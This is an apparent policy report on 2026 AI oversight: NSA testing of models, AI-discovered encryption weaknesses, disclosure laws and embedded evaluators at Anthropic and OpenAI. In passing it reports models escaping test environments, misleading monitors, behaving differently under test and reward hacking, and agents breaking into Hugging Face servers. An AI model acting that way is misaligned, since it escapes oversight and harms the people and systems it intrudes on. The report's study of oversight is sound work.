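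Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. VandeHei thinks the NSA's work on unreleased models almost certainly influenced the choice, but this is his inference. The force's stated job is to coordinate federal policy so that America "continues to lead", while protecting the interests of all Americans. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict between its duties, but a statute set out its powers, and it had to inform a committee of Congress. The president created the force and can change its task or dissolve it at any time.

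### Should the NSA lead the review?

VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the technical ability and staff to test top models as an attacker would. Deciding whether a model could break into a well-defended network takes people who know how such attacks work, and the NSA has trained them for decades. Its buildings and networks are also designed to keep foreign spies out, so a valuable model is safer there. Some tests have to be secret, because publishing them would show attackers what to look for and let developers train their models to pass.

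These are good reasons for the NSA to do much of the testing, but weaker reasons for its director to decide which models are covered. CAISI's agreements already allow classified tests with help from other agencies, so a civilian body could use the NSA's skills and make the decision itself. Budd wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together, although he didn't ask for CAISI to be in charge.

One objection is that the NSA's tests are narrow. The NSA breaks into computers, so it will look hardest at whether a model can do the same. But some of the worst problems inside companies in 2026 involved models that escaped their test environments or misled the people monitoring them. Hacking skill made those escapes more dangerous, but testing for it doesn't measure whether a model will try to escape.

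Critics from different parts of the political spectrum object to the lack of a public record. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute argues that the designation isn't voluntary, because the NSA makes it through a test that a company can neither see nor contest (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right about models that anyone can buy, but the NSA can't test an unreleased model until the developer hands it over. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public won't learn the criteria, the companies involved or the reasoning behind any result. Smaller AI companies also have a commercial complaint. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' fear that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start.

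The most serious objection is that the NSA wants to use the models it reviews. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One, citing New York Times interviews with current and former officials, reports that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A June directive told intelligence and defense agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. If a test shows that an unreleased model can break into a common brand of router, the NSA can warn the manufacturer or keep quiet and use the flaw abroad. The executive order also gave the agency a role in GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that collects software flaws and coordinates repairs, so the NSA may learn of flaws found by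 others before they are fixed.

Kosiba said that people at the NSA would always check that its use of AI complied with the law. That assurance addresses illegal surveillance, but delaying a release or keeping a flaw secret could be legal. No public evidence shows that the NSA has skewed a review to benefit its own operations. But it had a similar conflict of interest in the 1970s, when it advised the government on the Data Encryption Standard and pushed for a shorter key.

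The Senate's intelligence committee investigated that dispute and published a summary, and it could do the same here. A yearly count of the models that officials reviewed, delayed and rejected, with the legal basis for each decision, would reveal almost nothing about the tests to an attacker. It would show Congress whether the program was voluntary or had become a licensing system without a vote.

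### The five questions

1. **Who knew first, and for how long?** The developer's staff did. If a company follows the order, the government learns of a covered model up to 30 days before any other outsider, and possibly months after employees began using it.
2. **Who was told, and by what duty?** CAISI and the NSA see models because companies agree to share them. The order imposes no duty on a developer to tell anyone about a model.
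3. **Who could intervene?** The Commerce Department could suspend access through export controls, and did so once in public. The NSA's director can designate a model but has no power under the order to block it. According to VandeHei, the administration has stopped or pulled back several.
4. **What could outsiders verify?** They can read the order and the list of withheld records. They can't check the tests, the designations, the choice of partners or any rejection.
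5. **How did it become public?** The White House published the order. Most of the rest came from unnamed people at meetings and from one nonprofit's lawsuit.

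## The encryption weaknesses found by AI companies in 2026

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA tests how well new AI models can break into computers. During 2026 the models also became good at finding flaws in cryptography, which is the NSA's specialty. AI companies published some of their models' findings and reported others privately to the government. The NSA asked the companies to stop looking for more.

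### What the companies published

On July 28, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method for making digital signatures. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and similar methods, but nobody has built one yet.

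The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64, for example, cuts the work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, which is 18 billion billion times fewer. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack, which the model found in 60 hours for about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no user had to replace anything.

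In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had taken only weeks to find two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, a method already in use. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026) reports that one bypasses older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. Keys this short are left over from older systems, so the findings matter most to organizations that have not updated their equipment.

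On November 30 Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two newer standards meant to replace RSA. Unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical way to attack them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had first shown the results to the US government and to outside cryptographers, who belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) had reported the group's launch the day before the papers came out. The group's 21 members advise on how to disclose such discoveries responsibly, according to CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*.

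Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the group found the new method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic said it was only "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. Other cryptographers could read the papers and decide whether they agreed.

### What they told only the government

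VandeHei reports that the private talks between the Trump administration and the AI companies took place in the summer. He says Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, *The New York Times* reported on December 3. Faisal (2026), summarizing the story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the request came weeks earlier, before rumors spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher.

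The rumors were partly right by accident. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks much of the early talk came from people mistaking a forecast by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for news. Aaronson had said that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" and had predicted that some of their algorithms would break cryptography in current use.

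On December 2 the NSA confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but it named neither the companies nor the algorithms. It told the owners of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA also issued a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office. The same day, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

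Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They did not say whether they had found the same ones.

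A software patch usually corrects a programmer's mistake. When the mathematics behind an encryption method is weak, even a correctly written program is weak, so users have to lengthen the keys or replace the method.

### Where the accounts differ

The fullest account of a pause is a Reuters report of December 6, which Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The report relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

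| Account | Did the companies pause? | How serious is the threat? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSA notice, December 2 | No pause announced | A "significant threat", together with quantum computing |
| Joint statement by the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office, December 2 | No pause announced | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, December 5 | No pause announced | No immediate threat to the public |
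| Reuters, December 6 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused at the NSA's request | At least one important protocol is weaker than people had believed |
| VandeHei, December 6 | The administration asked, but it is unclear whether every company agreed | Nobody has cracked encryption, but the companies think they plausibly could with enough computing power |

The companies neither confirmed nor denied a pause, so their statements don't contradict Reuters. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards would limit the companies' own research as well as their customers'. But the companies also wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, so some testing may have continued.

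According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and Google's research came nearly to a standstill in November. The Information had separately reported a pause at OpenAI on November 30. Anthropic's lattice papers appeared during its reported pause, but it could have finished that work earlier. The pauses probably happened, though their scope is uncertain. A ban on new attacks would still allow much other work in cryptography.

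The two official descriptions of the threat came out on the same day, and both can be true. The phrase "immediate and widespread" excludes a serious threat that is some years away or that only a rich attacker could carry out. The NSA was also writing for people who have to keep information secret for a long time. It warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Some information, such as the name of a spy, may stay sensitive for decades.

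Some confirmation has come from Britain. The NSA briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The NCSC has the expertise to judge, but it is part of GCHQ, the NSA's closest partner, so it is not a disinterested reviewer. Academic cryptographers could provide an independent opinion, but they have mostly said nothing about the private findings, according to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, understands that those who know the details have promised secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke.

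### The rules the NSA is considering

Reuters reported that the NSA had shared proposed rules with AI companies. The sources described three measures.

1. People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance to do sensitive work in cryptography.
2. The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted code-breaking.
3. Companies would limit the ability of their commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

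Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. In the past, the Commerce Department was the main agency controlling cryptography exports.

The clearance rule would change who can work in the field, because AI companies employ foreign experts and would have to seek exemptions or give the work to Americans. The government often requires clearances for secret work it pays for, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from reading it. The rules on nuclear secrets can also bar physicists from reading their own work, but Congress wrote those rules into a statute.

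A first look would give the NSA the same conflict of interest as its review of whole models, since the agency could either warn the owners of vulnerable systems or use the weakness to read foreign messages. The government decides whether to reveal the security flaws it finds through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Soghoian thinks favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If he is right, the NSA could receive a finding under the new rules without any established procedure for deciding when to tell the public.

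Limits on commercial users would be hard to set well because someone who asks a model to attack a cipher may be a criminal, a student or the cipher's designer. Designers test ciphers by trying to break them, as Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged in their statement. A strict filter would block designers as well as criminals, but users could easily get past a loose one by claiming the request was for homework. Approving known researchers for fuller access might work better, but someone would have to decide who qualifies.

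### Should the government control this research?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast on December 6 that the government was right to take charge of how companies conduct code-breaking research and "who sees what when". He called encryption a special case because the government has a strong interest in it. The NSA knows far more than any company about who might use an attack and against whom, but its conflict of interest is a reason for caution.

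The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), she argues for careful disclosure but thinks a pause would mostly delay the people trying to repair the damage, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument approvingly in their statement of December 5. By then, according to Reuters, both had stopped the research at the NSA's request.

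Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. By some estimates, Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones, and one of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months.

The main disagreement is over how soon someone else would find the same weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that models this strong can do so without unusual luck. The HAWK attack took one researcher and $100,000, which many governments and criminal groups could afford. But both companies found the undisclosed weaknesses with unreleased models, so a rival may need to build a comparable model first. The 90-day gap is also an estimate for general ability and could be larger or smaller in cryptography.

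The fear of theft is the best argument for a pause. According to VandeHei, the companies believe they could plausibly break encryption if they devoted enough computing power to it. If they worked out the full attack, a spy could steal it, and it would be worth more to a thief than an undeveloped idea. But a pause leaves defenders unsure how bad the problem is. A bank deciding whether to replace its systems in one year or five would like to know whether the attack is likely to need a thousand times less computing power.

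Keeping the details secret for a while seems justified, because banks and governments need time to replace their cryptography. The case for stopping the research is weaker, since foreign researchers have no reason to stop and defenders need the results. Neither the government nor the companies have announced a date for publishing the findings or reviewing the secrecy. Setting a publication date, or at least a review date, would reassure outsiders that the delay was meant to give users time.

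In the 1970s the NSA had no law to stop academics from publishing, so it settled for a voluntary scheme. In 2026 the companies made the discoveries and took them to the agency. They were also easier to influence than the professors had been, because there were only three of them, they sold to the government, and the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could take a company's models off the market. The NSA had once pushed for a shorter key, but its public advice was now to adopt stronger methods quickly.

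### What users can check

A company that uses encryption cannot tell whether the discoveries affect it unless it knows which algorithm they concern. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his firm had been briefed and that "it's a big deal". He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk. Elliptic-curve cryptography does much the same job as RSA with shorter keys, and together they protect most web traffic, online banking and card payments.

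Others have tried to work out more. Soghoian collected their guesses:

- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, looked at which algorithms the NSA had flagged. He inferred that the discovery might affect common 256-bit elliptic curves and might not need a quantum computer.
- Bruce Schneier, the security writer, said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". He cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. To them it can mean that an attack is faster than it should be, even if nobody could afford to carry it out.
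- Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the warnings and that the matter was a strategic priority, not an emergency.

The NSA tells operators to remove several common algorithms, but Matishak and Martin note that its guidance does not describe them as broken, and that none of them is approved for national security systems anyway. The agency therefore had another reason to list them, which weakens Valsorda's inference. Schneier's tip agrees with Valsorda's analysis, but Schneier's source may have been repeating the same speculation.

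In the guidance, the NSA suggests larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet switch. This is reassuring because it would be strange advice if the agency knew of a practical attack on RSA keys of that size. But this reasoning depends on trusting the NSA, and many cryptographers do not.

According to Soghoian's summary of a December 3 statement, NIST, the civilian body that sets the standards, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon publish a faster schedule for retiring the older ones. The statement named no algorithms, and it appears to express confidence only in light of the lattice papers, not the private findings.

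Outsiders also cannot tell whether the NSA already knew. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but an intelligence agency that had been using a weakness for years would not disclose it. Soghoian points out that if the NSA did know, an earlier warning would have given everyone more time to prepare.

The companies could publish hashes of their cryptographic findings now, as Anthropic already does for its reports on software flaws. The hashes would not reveal an attack, but would let outsiders check later that the companies had the findings by the time the hashes were published. The companies mentioned no such step on December 5, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact times of discovery. A full break would be easier to demonstrate, because outsiders could set a test key and see whether the company recovered it. That test would not work for a weakness that only reduces the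 computation needed for an attack from an impossible amount to an enormous one.

Vague warnings also cause harm. The price of bitcoin fell steeply after the December 2 announcement, as bitcoin owners rely on elliptic curves to prove that their coins are theirs. Soghoian worries more about a hurried upgrade, which could be expensive and take down important systems.

### What officials advise

The NSA wants organizations to list every place where they use cryptography, assess the risks, and deal first with whatever will be hardest to change, which they can do without knowing which algorithm is weak. Devices with an algorithm built into the hardware are often the hardest to change, because a buyer who gets the wrong algorithm may have to replace the whole device. From January 1, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, according to *NSA urges faster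 move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

Officials also recommend "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding the system. This matters because the lattice papers have made Anthropic slightly less sure of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the algorithms organizations are supposed to move to. These are still the better choice, because the lattice attack is impractical, while the weaknesses in the older methods are real enough for two governments to act on. But organizations that install them should plan for a possible further change.

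Anthropic and OpenAI plan to convert their systems by mid-2027, and Google had already recommended 2029. Otto reports that an executive order in June moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin say the order allows until 2035 overall but requires the most important systems to change their encryption keys by 2030 and their digital signatures by 2031. Otto may be describing only the most important systems.

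Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, advised most users to take a measured approach and attend to their general security. Organizations can ask their cloud provider about its plans. Individuals can install updates, since browsers and phones get new encryption that way. These steps don't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.

### The five questions

1. **Who knew first, and for how long?** Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI did, unless the NSA had found the weaknesses earlier and kept quiet. The companies are withholding the dates. If the findings led to Anthropic's reported pause in October, its lead time was at least a month, and the public still doesn't know what the weaknesses are.
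2. **Who was told, and by what duty?** The companies told the NSA and CAISI, and have not cited any law that required it. The NSA briefed its British counterparts, and Cloudflare also received a briefing.
3. **Who could intervene?** The NSA could ask for a pause, and the companies apparently agreed. Nobody has identified a law that would have let the agency order one.
4. **What could outsiders verify?** They could check the lattice papers. For the undisclosed weaknesses they have only the word of two companies and two governments.
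5. **How did it become public?** Rumors came first, and then the government's warnings of December 2. The press connected the warnings to OpenAI and Anthropic the next day, and the companies confirmed it on December 5.

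## Disclosure laws and outside assessors inside AI companies

When Anthropic and OpenAI told the NSA about weaknesses in encryption, they cited no law requiring it. California and New York have each passed a disclosure law for the largest AI developers, and the European Union has a broader one. Legislators wrote all three mainly with products in mind, so their requirements for a model that only the company's own staff use are not obvious. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also let outside evaluators into their offices, which no law required.

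### What California requires

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*).

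The company must also publish a report on each new frontier model, but only when it makes the model available to outsiders. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This requirement should cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which had no planned release.

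Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrower than the name suggests. Losing control of a model counts if somebody is killed or injured. Deception by a model counts if it was an attempt to subvert the developer's controls, happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and materially raised catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company's servers that physically hurts nobody, like the one by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July, may not qualify.

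The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from 2027 the office must publish a yearly report that combines and anonymizes the details of incidents. A company can cut trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but it must describe the kind of information it cut and explain why. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't give any official the power to stop a company from training or using a model.

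### Protection for employees who speak up

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A company may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and update the employee monthly on the investigation.

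The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who uses an internal model all day and sees it misbehave may not be covered. California's general labor law already protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or violation to the authorities, so this limit matters most for dangers that break no law. Neither law does much to protect someone who talks to a reporter about unreleased models.

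### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Much of its text is nearly identical to California's, including the requirements for a framework and for confidential summaries of internal-use risks. But New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and requires them to register.

SB 53 does not specify how California officials will know which companies it covers. New York addresses this by requiring registration. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years. The filing identifies the company but not its internal models. The law also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York,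 and the companies in these cases do much of their work in California.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own, but New York's general labor law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

### The European rules

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice can be due before the model is finished. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies that sign it can meet their other duties.

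Whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company depends on several passages read together. Its duties for models start when a company places one "on the market", but the Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the law, a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes under certain conditions, but it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

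Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in operational use inside a company. They don't think companies could avoid it by calling the work research, because the exemption is for systems built solely for scientific research, and using a model to speed up commercial development should not qualify. Their reading is sensible, but no court has tested it, and recitals help interpret a law but are not binding. A company could also argue that it had put nothing into service in the EU if it let its staff in San Francisco use a model but kept it away from its European offices.

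The code also requires a detailed report on a model only when the company places it on the market. Until then, regulators mainly have the company's general framework and any reports of serious incidents. Kwon and Casper therefore think European regulators would see little of what an internal model can do. But if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, as they also argue, the detailed report should be due for internal models too. The Commission could settle the question by requesting a report on one.

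| Duty | When it begins | Does it reach a model never released? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53: public risk framework | In force since January 2026 | Yes |
| SB 53: public report on a model | When outsiders get the model | No |
| SB 53: confidential summary of internal-use risks | Every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Yes |
| SB 53: incident report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Yes |
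| RAISE Act: similar duties, with 72 hours for incidents | January 2027 | As in California |
| RAISE Act: registration | Before work on a frontier model in New York | It identifies the company, not the model |
| EU Act: notice to the Commission | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or knowing the model will | Probably, but untested |
| EU code: serious incident reports | At any stage | Probably, but untested |
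| EU code: detailed model report | When the model goes on the market | Disputed |

### The military exclusion

The EU Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a ministry, an intelligence agency or a private contractor.

The Act doesn't apply when an army uses software to pick out vehicles in satellite pictures, but it does apply if the border police use the same software for ordinary law enforcement. The institution that holds the system is therefore the first to decide whether the law covers it, because it decides what the system is for. It can also classify the records that would show whether the system was used only for military or national security purposes. A regulator who suspects that an agency has defined "national security" too broadly may have no right to see the evidence.

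The exclusion exists because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Their governments were never likely to let the EU inspect their armies, and national parliaments and courts can still supervise military AI under their own laws. The exclusion also applies only to systems, so a company that sells a model to the public keeps its duties for that model even if an army is among the customers. But the Act would not require any record of a system that a defense ministry built and used only for itself.

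### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper examined these laws and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026. They sorted the problems with internal models into three gaps.

The first is scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a company to review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". It could depend on the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. Anthropic said it used Model 2 "heavily", which should qualify on any reading, but a company with fifty researchers testing a new model could honestly think its use was not extensive.

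Another problem is that an internal model can keep changing after it is assessed. Companies release models in versions because customers want a stable product, but an internal model has no such customers. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then retrains a little every day in February, while connecting it to more internal tools. By March it can do much more than it could when it was assessed, but no single change was big enough to report under the criteria, which the company writes itself.

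The third gap is information. A regulator cannot ask about a powerful internal model without knowing it exists, and often only the company can disclose that. The company's report is a summary, and the state laws provide no independent way to check it against the test results. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work at the plant and can watch the monitoring data.

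Their paper analyzes legal texts, so it can't show how companies behave in practice. Its claim that internal use gives off no signals at all has also proved too strong, since over the rest of 2026 outsiders learned about internal models from a hacked company, a leaked blog post, mathematical proofs and worried employees. Still, a regulator can't rely on leaks, and the paper's point about summaries has held up well.

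### METR inside Anthropic

An outside assessor working inside an AI company might learn what a quarterly summary leaves out. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has worked with AI companies for years, but it had few rights in its early projects. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that its work on GPT-4 and Claude in that period should not count as an audit. METR had signed nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

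After that, evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for instance whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Apollo, a safety organization, wants to be an embedded assessor, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

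In September Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees got desks, company equipment, and access to internal tools similar to the access Anthropic's own risk teams have. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories fixed in advance, and Anthropic decides which information falls into those categories.

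The first big result came three weeks later, from METR's work at Anthropic. METR had already been working there since August 12, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

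METR roughly estimated the acceleration at 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of general ability, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. If the figure is near 1.9, each quarterly summary California receives now covers nearly six months of progress at the old rate.

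METR also checked whether Anthropic's public account matched its private one, which outsiders could not have done. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic had said that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and added that it might plausibly have passed that level. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

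The public sentence was defensible, but a reader would have come away with the wrong impression, and without METR nobody outside would have known.

Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. For this project, it had the right to cut any non-public information, not just the fixed categories in the October announcement. METR had kept the right to reveal that cuts had been made and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

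### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman responded to Amodei's promise on September 12 by promising that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The access is narrower than Altman promised.

Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This is the longer of the two arrangements whose terms are known in some detail. The staff will examine whether training rewards such behavior, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone monitoring the model's reasoning would notice. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly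 what limits it worked under.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will work on site and review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (finding a way to score well without doing the task). They will check OpenAI's tests more than its models, which is useful because companies cite such tests when they call a model safe.

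| | METR at Anthropic | The four at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Six people, with internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | A secure on-site environment, with access limited to each project |
| Scope | Broad, including safety practices, incidents and training | Agreed project by project |
| Duration | Continuing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
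| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Each publishes independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic, in categories set in advance | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Who can end it | No law makes Anthropic continue | Apollo's and Transluce's projects end on schedule, and no law makes OpenAI renew them |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's program much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. But he says OpenAI appears to be backing away from Altman's pledge, since its announcement mentioned only the weaker commitment in the White House accord.

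A narrow project gives assessors a clear place to start. Transluce has a question it can probably answer in six weeks, while six people with access to a whole company may not know where to look. But OpenAI agreed to the question beforehand, and if the most worrying thing at the company lies outside all four projects, no outsider has a reason to look there.

### How far the comparison with bank examiners goes

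Anthropic has compared METR's team to resident bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair about where the team works, but the team does not have a bank examiner's powers.

Federal law lets examiners of American national banks look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime. If examiners find an unsafe practice, their agency can order the bank to stop it and, in serious cases, remove executives. A bank can complain about its examiners but can't dismiss them. By contrast, METR, an outside assessor, can ask Anthropic questions and publish what Anthropic doesn't cut.

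*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. The detailed terms, which Anthropic announced a month later, do little to change this. Anthropic's promise not to veto findings has some value while the arrangement lasts, but the main penalty for ending the arrangement would be embarrassment.

Within a week of finishing its work, METR said publicly that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold. Bank examination reports, by contrast, are confidential. A bank may not publish its own, and depositors usually don't know what the examiners think. METR offers far more transparency than bank examiners do, but much less oversight.

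Regulators may also fail to use their legal powers in time. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings still open. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough.

### Bills in Congress

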